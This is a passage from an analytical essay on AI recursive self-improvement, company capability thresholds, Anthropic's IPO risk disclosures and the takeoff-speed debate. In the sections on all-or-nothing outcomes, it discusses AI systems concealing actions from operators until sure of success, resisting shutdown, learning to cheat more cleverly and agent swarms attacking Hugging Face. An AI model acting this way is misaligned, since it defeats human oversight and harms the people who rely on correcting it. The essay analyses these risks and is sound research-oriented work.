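On the same day, OpenAI published figures on how much its researchers already use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours because AI agents now solve most of the problems people used to bring to them. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed human help. The software developer Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

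Later that month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He was also concerned about the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He called for slower progress and thought that even an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that AI, carefully used, could be "the latest in a long line of technological miracles".

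Anthropic had sounded less urgent earlier in the year. Its *When AI builds itself* said of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet" and that it was not inevitable, though it could arrive before most institutions were ready. Amodei's botnet forecast goes further, and its timing will have been wrong if no AI system has that ability by September 2027.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted his own warning on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving." TheWrap quotes the post at length, and *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) gives more of his reasoning. Wang begins with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students whose hardest problems, in his view, demand more raw intelligence than most people's jobs. Models began to excel at it in December 2024. They still lacked know-how, and two years of work supplied enough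 of it to make them very good at coding and cybersecurity.

Wang's next example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved it with Claude's help, and other mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang argues that AI research is much less demanding than that problem, so models will be intelligent enough to automate all of it.

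The last step is the weak one even if the proof holds, because it ranks mathematics and AI research on one scale of difficulty, although they call for different skills. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but an AI researcher has to choose which experiments are worth running and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. Wang says that the remaining gaps are domain knowledge, "plumbing" and experimentation, but experimentation is a large part of AI research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites a study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but kept following approaches that had plainly failed.

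Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". In a second post, he said that Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory, including Meta, to devote most of its computing power to serving people and customers rather than to self-improvement. Meta's two leaders thus present the product as a way to avoid the threshold. Their proposal would also suit a company that makes its money from consumer services.

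Google's public language has been more cheerful. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products for developers, as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The remark includes no measurement or warning, and it is too short to show whether he meant more than engineers working faster with AI tools.

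### Thresholds in policies and contracts

An essay commits its author to very little. The companies have also written thresholds into their safety policies, where reaching one should change what the company does. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, the levels were these:

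- High: the model helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had gained a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI would then require stronger security.
- Critical: the model is a superhuman research scientist, or it makes a whole generation of improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs.

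OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from its o1 model to o3. That step would take about four weeks instead of about 20 at the earlier rate, so a year would bring 13 such steps instead of two or three.

Anthropic set its threshold at a smaller acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It described acceleration as dramatic if AI caused two years of that growth to happen in one, a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

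By those figures, Anthropic's threshold was twice the previous pace of progress and OpenAI's was five times. Both describe a faster rate of progress rather than a sudden jump. If AI had tripled a laboratory's pace, the laboratory would have passed Anthropic's threshold but might be well short of OpenAI's, so two companies could look at the same data and disagree about whether the threshold had arrived.

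Companies can also move these lines, since they write the policies themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, has sections on risk reports and outside review of them, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Pachocki wants such policies to become "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. A company could then no longer relax a standard just because it was about to fail it.

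OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, contained a legally binding threshold. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This definition puts the threshold in product terms, because a system could meet it by selling very well without matching people at most cognitive work.

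The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that it had arrived. In October 2025 the companies changed the terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. Some terms, such as OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft, still depended on the panel's decision. The companies took the threshold seriously enough to negotiate over it, and the new terms meant that crossing it would disrupt their business much less.

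### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its threshold under stricter rules when it prepared to go public in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page prospectus dealt with risk. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown, and that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard for people to detect. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly list many risks.

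On 2 November Anthropic amended its filing with a more specific warning that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The amendment is quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter in a personal capacity. According to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and its expectations for its next generation of models. It had determined that no existing model met the definition, though it was still assessing the data.

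Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research until after they happened, and that this could happen again. This matters more than the forecast because it has already happened. A safety policy that takes effect at a threshold works only if the company knows when it has reached that threshold. If a laboratory with all its own data can miss a change of pace, regulators who rely on its reports could miss it for longer.

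Readers of the first version disagreed about how frank it was. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compared the prospectus with Anthropic's own warnings elsewhere and thought the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound like a normal company. CBS News compared it with other companies' filings and found the risk section extraordinary. Thezvi also noticed that "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, was the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement. Anthropic therefore presented self-improvement to investors as both its strategy and a risk to the company.

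American securities law lets investors sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits a material fact, so the disclosure carries more weight than a blog post. But the law also encourages companies to warn too much, because a company that omits a danger may owe large damages if the danger materialises, while an extra warning carries little risk. The S-1 is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considered the event plausible enough to matter to investors, but weaker evidence that the event will happen. The sentence about past failures is stronger evidence than the forecast, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing fact about itself.

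### Whom each framing serves

Sociologists of technology study the effects of forecasts as well as their accuracy. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente described how promises about a technology attract money and allies. Once enough people accept a promise, it becomes a requirement, and each firm feels it must pursue the technology because its rivals will. Pachocki's reason for working on self-improvement and the business plan in Anthropic's filing both fit this pattern, in which a forecast can help create the race it describes even if the forecaster sincerely believes it.

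The idea that companies use product talk to reassure customers and regulators fits some of their statements better than others. It fits OpenAI's 2025 post, which asked for light regulation of current systems on the ground that AI at this level was more or less here already. It fits Amodei's second essay badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he described the threshold to lawmakers and asked them to act on it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals included independent tests, with government power to block models that officials judge unsafe. A company that only wanted to reassure regulators would be unlikely to propose that.

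Anthropic could still benefit from the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argued that Amodei's plan would let established companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve their lead. Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He therefore expects Anthropic to keep its advantage, but nothing on the record shows that this is why he wants the slowdown.

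If talk of a threshold mainly attracts capital and prestige, investors should hear the most of it. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom". He points out that Anthropic was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation just as METR, an independent evaluator, published a report on the company's acceleration, and that Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence from the report. Investors could therefore respond to the headline without being able to check it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* raises the same problem of timing about both Anthropic and xAI.

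The aim of selling shares explains the promise of self-improvement better than the warnings about it. The prospect that a company's AI will soon build better AI plainly appeals to investors, and Anthropic put it at the centre of its plan. The danger that we may lose control of such AI appears among the risks in the filing, where thezvi found it toned down. If fear sold the shares, Anthropic would have had every reason to emphasize that danger.

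Fear may do more for recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He was also working on AI's dangers in 2016, before Anthropic existed and needed investors. In a 2025 profile, Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, he said that he wanted to speak more forcefully as AI became more powerful. This counts against the view that he invented the danger for the listing, though the benefits to Anthropic could still affect how or when he talks about it.

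### What the warnings have cost

A warning is more credible if the speaker gives something up by making it. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not think the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

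Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. These steps are stronger evidence than OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year, which followed incidents, because a company in the middle of a scandal has other reasons to stop. They also go beyond thezvi's reading of the first S-1, in which Anthropic seemed unwilling to pace the frontier alone.

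Anthropic gave up time in the race without any visible loss of capital. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter, though one morning's trading cannot show what investors were thinking. Anthropic also set itself a shorter delay than the one it wants in law. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones, with an exception for safety work, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

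Meta can also point to a sacrifice, since Wang says it delayed its Muse model for months. The delays, the filings and the share price are facts, but whether the warnings are marketing or disinterested is still a matter of inference.

### Where the leaders disagree

Huang and Amodei disagree most sharply. Huang regards recursive self-improvement as a fashionable name for familiar engineering, while Amodei says it is causing a speed-up that safety work cannot match. They disagree partly because the term is used for different things. Hyperdimensional distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor by itself. Railways are an example of weak recursion because they carried the materials for more railways. There is no known example of strong recursion.

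Huang is describing the weak kind of loop, while Amodei most wants to prevent the strong kind. Amodei agrees that today's AI is not capable of the strong kind, so both could be right about the present. They differ over whether a weak loop can become dangerous before it becomes a strong one. Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next. Huang's tests before release would come too late to stop a hidden flaw from spreading from one model to its successor inside a laboratory. But Amodei's rule would be hard to justify if repeated waiting periods revealed nothing that ordinary testing had missed. Hyperdimensional takes a position between them, supporting embedded evaluators and laws that keep people in control but opposing a ban on using AI to improve AI.

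The two men also disagree about trade. Amodei has called for controls on chip exports to China, and Big Technology reports that Huang publicly rebuked him for this in 2025. Huang sells chips, and the controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so each man's position suits his company.

Other leaders side with Amodei on speed. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Their agreement does not cover whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Wang calls it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, though he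 says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The blogger behind thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei must believe careful work can make the risks very small, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, but that he asserts this without arguing for it.

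## Why might a small gain in capability have a very large effect?

Amodei and Pachocki base their warnings mainly on AI taking over AI research. An older group of arguments for a threshold would still apply if people kept doing all of that research. According to these arguments, a modest improvement in a mind can make an enormous difference to what it achieves, so capability could rise smoothly while its consequences changed abruptly.

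### The debate since 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find the right design and quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that intelligence has many messy parts, that many organisations would develop them, and that no one team would get far ahead. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploads, copies of human brains that run on computers. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than uploading, which makes Hanson's version of the argument less relevant.

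Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique behind ChatGPT, then became the leading gradualist. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI would transform the world through continuous acceleration rather than through a breakthrough in a small group. He had two premises:

- Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, because the slightly worse one is easier to build.
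- The slightly worse AI would already transform the world. Economic growth would be almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as with the incredibly intelligent one.

If he was right, superintelligence would arrive in a world that AI had already made very strange, and people would have had some time to react.

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on this post and then debated it with Christiano. He largely accepted the first premise, because one can nearly always find a precursor by looking hard enough. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. He rejected the second because a technology with 95% of the parts need not have even 10% of the effect. As an example, he asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

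The nuclear pile is a better example than Amazon of a small gain having a very large effect. An almost critical pile yields very little power, whether or not a better one exists. A shop that is almost as good as Amazon may fail because its customers can go to Amazon instead, but the best AI of its day has no better rival to lose customers to.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Both sides often cite human evolution, the one clear case in which a small change in a mind had a huge effect. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, writes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with earlier progress. Our brains are only three or four times the size of theirs, with few known differences in design. If AI capability depends on computing power in a similar way, developers could cross an equivalent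 gap quickly. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year, a rate at which a 3.5-fold increase takes just over four months.

The same figure also weakens the argument. Effective compute would have gone through about 17 increases of that size between early 2018 and early 2024, and none of them produced a gap between two generations of models as large as the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. Extra size alone is evidently not enough, so the argument depends on there being a particular point at which a little more size, or a small change of design, has a very large effect. We can't tell from the human case where that point lies for AI, or whether AI has already passed it.

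*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's reply that evolution favours whatever improves fitness in the current environment and never selects a change because it will be useful later. Ability in one domain may therefore surge in one period and stagnate or decline in another. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for engineering, so it is unsurprising that they are useless at it and that a fairly small change made such a difference. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so Christiano expects the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to have a good part of the economic value of a human-level system.

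Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select humans for engineering either. Our ancestors chipped handaxes, made water pouches and outwitted each other, and the brains that evolved for this proved general enough to build a nuclear plant. He thinks chimpanzees can't do such work because it requires mastering many unfamiliar fields, and they are not general enough to do that. He concludes that a small design change can add a great deal of generality, since evolution produced one that did by accident.

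Christiano can accept all of that, because one would expect large unexploited gains in a trait that isn't under selection. The question is whether AI developers could also leave such a gain unexploited. One participant in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a related forum discussion, thinks that simple, powerful changes to chimpanzees probably did exist, and asks whether we should expect people to miss the equivalent changes to AI. Evolution favours traits that help immediately, and a capacity for culture may do little for the first animals that have it. People can plan further ahead, but developers also work to targets, and a training run that scores a model on tasks lasting minutes or hours won't reward an ability that is useful only over months. Developers could overlook such an ability for a while, though presumably not for as long as evolution could.

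Another version of the argument compares people with each other. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was far better than most people at making technology. Christiano thought his reply was somewhat weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technological aptitude. He tried an analogy with running. Suppose the gap between an ordinary person and von Neumann is like four standard deviations of running speed, or about 50%. Cars took around eight years for each 50% improvement in the land speed record, and computing might improve ten times as fast, which gives roughly ten months. He admitted he liked the analogy less once it seemed to undermine his point. Progress from an average mind to a von Neumann in ten months could be continuous, but hardly any institution could prepare for it in that time.

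After considering the question, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That is a sensible response to a single precedent that nobody can rerun.

### The missing ingredient

Even people who doubt that brains can tell us much about AI may suspect that current systems lack one particular ability. A common candidate is continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said he had been arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

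Models can already write code and draft contracts, but if Bostrom is right, in many jobs they are still like a brilliant recruit on the first day, who has yet to learn how the workplace operates. If the same gap holds AI back in accounting, law and hospital administration, filling it would make AI much more useful in all of them at about the same time. The effect on society could then be abrupt even if benchmark scores had risen steadily.

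The reply, based on Christiano's first premise, is that somebody will sell a poor version of continual learning before anybody has a good one. Companies already sell poor versions, which keep notes between sessions and search a customer's files, and several of the familiar methods on Huang's list help a system gather experience as it works. Each improvement should add a few more uses, which would spread the effect over several years.

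How well this reply works depends on whether a slightly worse product is also only slightly less useful, and some simple arithmetic shows why it might not be. Imagine an AI system that gains 10 units of know-how a week and keeps a share *r* of what it already knew. After *n* weeks it has

know-how = 10 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

Over time this approaches 10/(1 − r). A system that keeps 90% each week levels off at 100 units, while one that keeps 99%, only nine percentage points more, levels off at 1,000. An employer whose work requires 300 units could never use the first system, but could rely on the second after about 36 weeks.

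The advantage also takes time to build up over the 36 weeks, so people could watch it happen. After ten weeks, the better system has 96 units and the worse one 65. People would have less warning if thousands of copies could pool what they learned.

These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones. They could give successive generations of models the same job for three months and compare the last week's work with the first week's. If each generation improves over the three months a little more than its predecessor did, Christiano's reply holds. If several generations hardly improve and the next improves enormously, the missing-ingredient argument is right, at least about this ingredient.

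The ingredient might also be an algorithm. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that AI could be solving some crucial problem by a method whose number of steps grows far too quickly with the size of the problem. For a million items, a method that takes n² steps needs a trillion of them, and one that takes n log₂ n needs about 20 million, so a single idea would cut the work by a factor of 50,000. Christiano replied that he knew of no leap like this with a significant economic impact, and that his view would probably change a lot if such leaps were common.

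### All-or-nothing outcomes

An AI system that almost defeats an attempt to shut it down still gets shut down. Christiano's second premise is weakest for outcomes like this, where a slightly worse system can have a much smaller effect.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions. It has a strong reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. An AI that is certain it can hide everything might misbehave at once, though it could be only slightly more capable. Yudkowsky thought the two might even appear within hours of each other.

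Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each of which must go unnoticed, and the chances of hiding them are independent. If the chance is 95% per step, the whole plan stays hidden less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it stays hidden 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A system that could estimate these odds would have no reason to try anything until quite late, and its operators would see only good behaviour until then.

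For this reason Yudkowsky thought economic growth was the wrong thing to watch. Regulation and habit prevent a moderately capable AI from doing much of what it could do in the economy. He told Christiano that he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly.

Nate Soares of MIRI made a related argument in 2022. He expects an AI system's abilities to begin, at some point, to generalise far beyond its training, into fields like physics and bioengineering, while the good behaviour that training instilled will not. He called this the "sharp left turn". His precedent is again humans, whom evolution shaped to have children but who later invented contraception.

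*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human evolution is a poor precedent for a sudden take-off in AI. Each animal learns from scratch and takes the equivalent of billions of learning steps in its lifetime, while evolution makes one small change to the genes. Almost everything animals learned was therefore lost when they died, until humans could pass it on through culture, and a sudden take-off was bound to follow. An AI training run already builds on its own earlier progress, so there is no comparable waste of learning that could be ended to produce a similar jump.

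This is a good objection to arguing from evolution, but it has a gap. A model with fixed weights loses most of what it works out during use unless somebody saves it for later training. So the loss of learning that made the human take-off so sudden will continue, on a smaller scale, until models can learn continually.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that the outcome is all-or-nothing, regardless of how fast AI progresses. People can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower them, but the methods then have to work on a system that could. If the methods fail, nobody gets to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test extensively on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

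Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that people must succeed on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn from earlier failures. Space engineers learned a great deal from the probes they lost. His answer holds only if weaker AI systems fail where people can see them, and so far some have. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, treats the Hugging Face attack as having followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for total control.

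The attack is evidence against the strict version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which AI systems behave well until they are sure to win. Those agents acted without being sure, and people caught them. But Christiano also reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If that became common, operators would see fewer incidents as the danger grew, and they could easily conclude that the systems were safe.

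### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano made these points in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He said he had no quantitative model and that any number would be a subjective opinion. His own guess was about even odds if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which he hoped they would not do.

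In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. His near-term dates vary. In the first lecture he spoke of meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him in the second as saying six to 18. His one-in-three figure also means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year, even if nobody slows down.

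Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a laboratory that saw its systems going wrong might be unable to slow down, because a thief would already be running copies of them. This advice has no obvious benefit for OpenAI.

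Paul Christiano, the leading gradualist, does not appear to have changed sides, though he admits to one mistake. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Christiano also saw "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth. Zvi observes that, apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016.

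Most of the 2018 argument still holds. Christiano now cites data consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the past 6 to 12 months, which would be an acceleration rather than a sudden jump. Many companies have sold a long series of precursors, as his first premise implied. He also predicted that people would probably be panicking before incredibly powerful AI arrived, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress.

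His second premise is harder to defend. World output has lately grown by about 13% every four years, yet he thinks AI that could overthrow a government may be a year away. He could answer that the premise doesn't apply yet because today's models are much worse than superintelligence, rather than slightly worse. That defence works, but if a year of progress separates today's models from superintelligence, the slightly worse systems that were supposed to give the warning might exist for only a few weeks.

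Christiano's own test for a slow takeoff supports the same conclusion. It requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If superintelligence came in 2027, the takeoff could be slow by this test only if the economy then took several years to respond.

Mathematics may be an example of a threshold in effects. BetaKit reports that AI drove a surge of mathematical results in October 2026, and Christiano argued that these surpassed the results of the previous decade. Mathematicians had already used AI for years, with much smaller results. This fits the idea that a field can change abruptly once models are good enough to complete the work, regardless of how benchmark scores were changing at the time. But mathematics is unusually favourable to such a change, because proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory or a regulator's permission. Christiano wonders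 whether the same could happen in machine learning, which he calls "messier" and more dependent on computing power.

### The case for gradual effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known academic case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate four things that people tend to run together:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
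- Innovation turns the methods into products that people and firms can use.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

Society may change slowly even when invention is quick, because each has its own speed limit. Factory owners got little out of electricity at first, because they only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar course, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

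In a survey from August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. These figures predate the agents that now work for hours at a time, so they are better evidence that people can try a product without depending on it than of how much people use AI today.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses more recent figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the length of task AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those trends implied. Ordinary barriers to adoption can't explain much of the gap, since OpenAI's researchers are expert users with every reason to use their own product. The gap looks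 more like a shortfall in ability, of the kind that a missing ingredient would cause. Naam's data counts against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the effects would be gradual if somebody found the ingredient.

Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the chimpanzee argument by comparing ancient and modern humans, who have much the same brains. Modern humans are vastly more powerful because of accumulated knowledge and tools. On this view, a better brain was only the start, and most of human power took tens of thousands of years to build. Yudkowsky's side could reply that an AI system starts with much of that knowledge because it was trained on it. The system would still have to obtain the tools, and how long that takes depends largely on whether anyone can stop it.

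New technology spreads slowly because buyers, regulators and staff all have to agree to it. An AI system that acts without permission doesn't have to wait for their agreement. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone there deciding to adopt them. *AI as Normal Technology* is therefore persuasive about jobs and productivity, but much less persuasive about the all-or-nothing outcomes that worry Yudkowsky and Christiano.

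Even change that people agree to at every step could end badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, citizens and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its voters. Firms that gain from the change can use their money to influence politics and culture in ways that speed it up, and organisations that insist on keeping people lose to those that don't. The paper argues that this could make the loss of human influence irreversible without a jump in capability or a plot by any AI. The argument also depends on an uncertain premise, that people would fail to coordinate while they still had the votes and the money to do so. If it is right, people may not use the time that slow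 diffusion gives them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind take a position between these views. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place machine intelligence on a continuum whose far end is Universal AI, a theoretical ideal. They set the bar for superintelligence higher than Bostrom did: a system has to be more capable than large organisations of people, not just than individuals. They discuss four routes to it from AGI, which may overlap:

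- scaling up AGI;
- a new paradigm, which would be a missing ingredient in the sense used here;
- large collectives of AI agents;
- recursive improvement.

They suggest that AI might bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology, rather than one transformative step when human-level AGI arrives. This doesn't imply slow change, because they base the suggestion on the possibility that AI progress keeps accelerating. A series of changes resembles a gradual process only if there is enough time between them. Ten transformations in 50 years would leave about five years for each, but people might experience ten in two years as a single upheaval.

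### What 2027 could test

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published at the end of November 2026, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI more competent than any human expert, at above 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, and both thought that either number called for a serious plan. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, with full automation most likely around 2040.

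If 2027 passed without superintelligence, Kokotajlo would have been wrong about the date. That would hardly count against Christiano, who gave that outcome about a two-in-three chance, and it wouldn't affect the chimpanzee and all-or-nothing arguments, since neither includes a date. Economic statistics are a better test of Christiano's 2018 view. His second premise would look right after all if world growth climbed to 5% and then 10% while AI was still clearly short of superintelligence. If growth stayed near 3% while AI surpassed experts in one field after another, Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast would look better.

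Researchers can also test concealment without waiting for an incident, by training a model to hide something and asking a separate team to find it. A success rate that fell with each generation of models would support Yudkowsky, while a stable or rising rate would support the people who expect to learn from weaker systems. Neither result could show whether a system able to defeat correction would choose to do so, because the only direct test is to build one.

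## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Researchers can train the same language model design at several sizes and check when each ability appears, whereas they can't rerun human evolution to see where a slightly better brain starts to make an enormous difference. In 2022, many abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, with no sign of them in smaller ones. Much of that suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers, though later experiments found some abrupt changes that scoring can't explain.

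### The curves of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper gathers published results for five families of models (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) and plots test scores against the amount of computation used in training. On many tests, scores stayed near the level of guessing as computation increased, then rose steeply.

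In one test of short sums, GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they had 13 billion parameters, or weights, and LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models failed Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might be the cause, but PaLM later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

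The size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing while a GPT-3 model almost three times as large did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues also warned that risks could emerge in the same way, and mentioned deception as one that might appear in future models. Tests of smaller models would not reveal a risk that emerged this way.

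### The scoring rule

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for many of these jumps. Arithmetic tests usually give full marks for an exact answer and none for any other. A model that gets more digits right as it grows will therefore score close to zero until it gets nearly all of them right.

The arithmetic is the same as for the 100-step plan that had to stay hidden. If an answer needs *L* independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, then

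chance of a fully correct answer = p^L.

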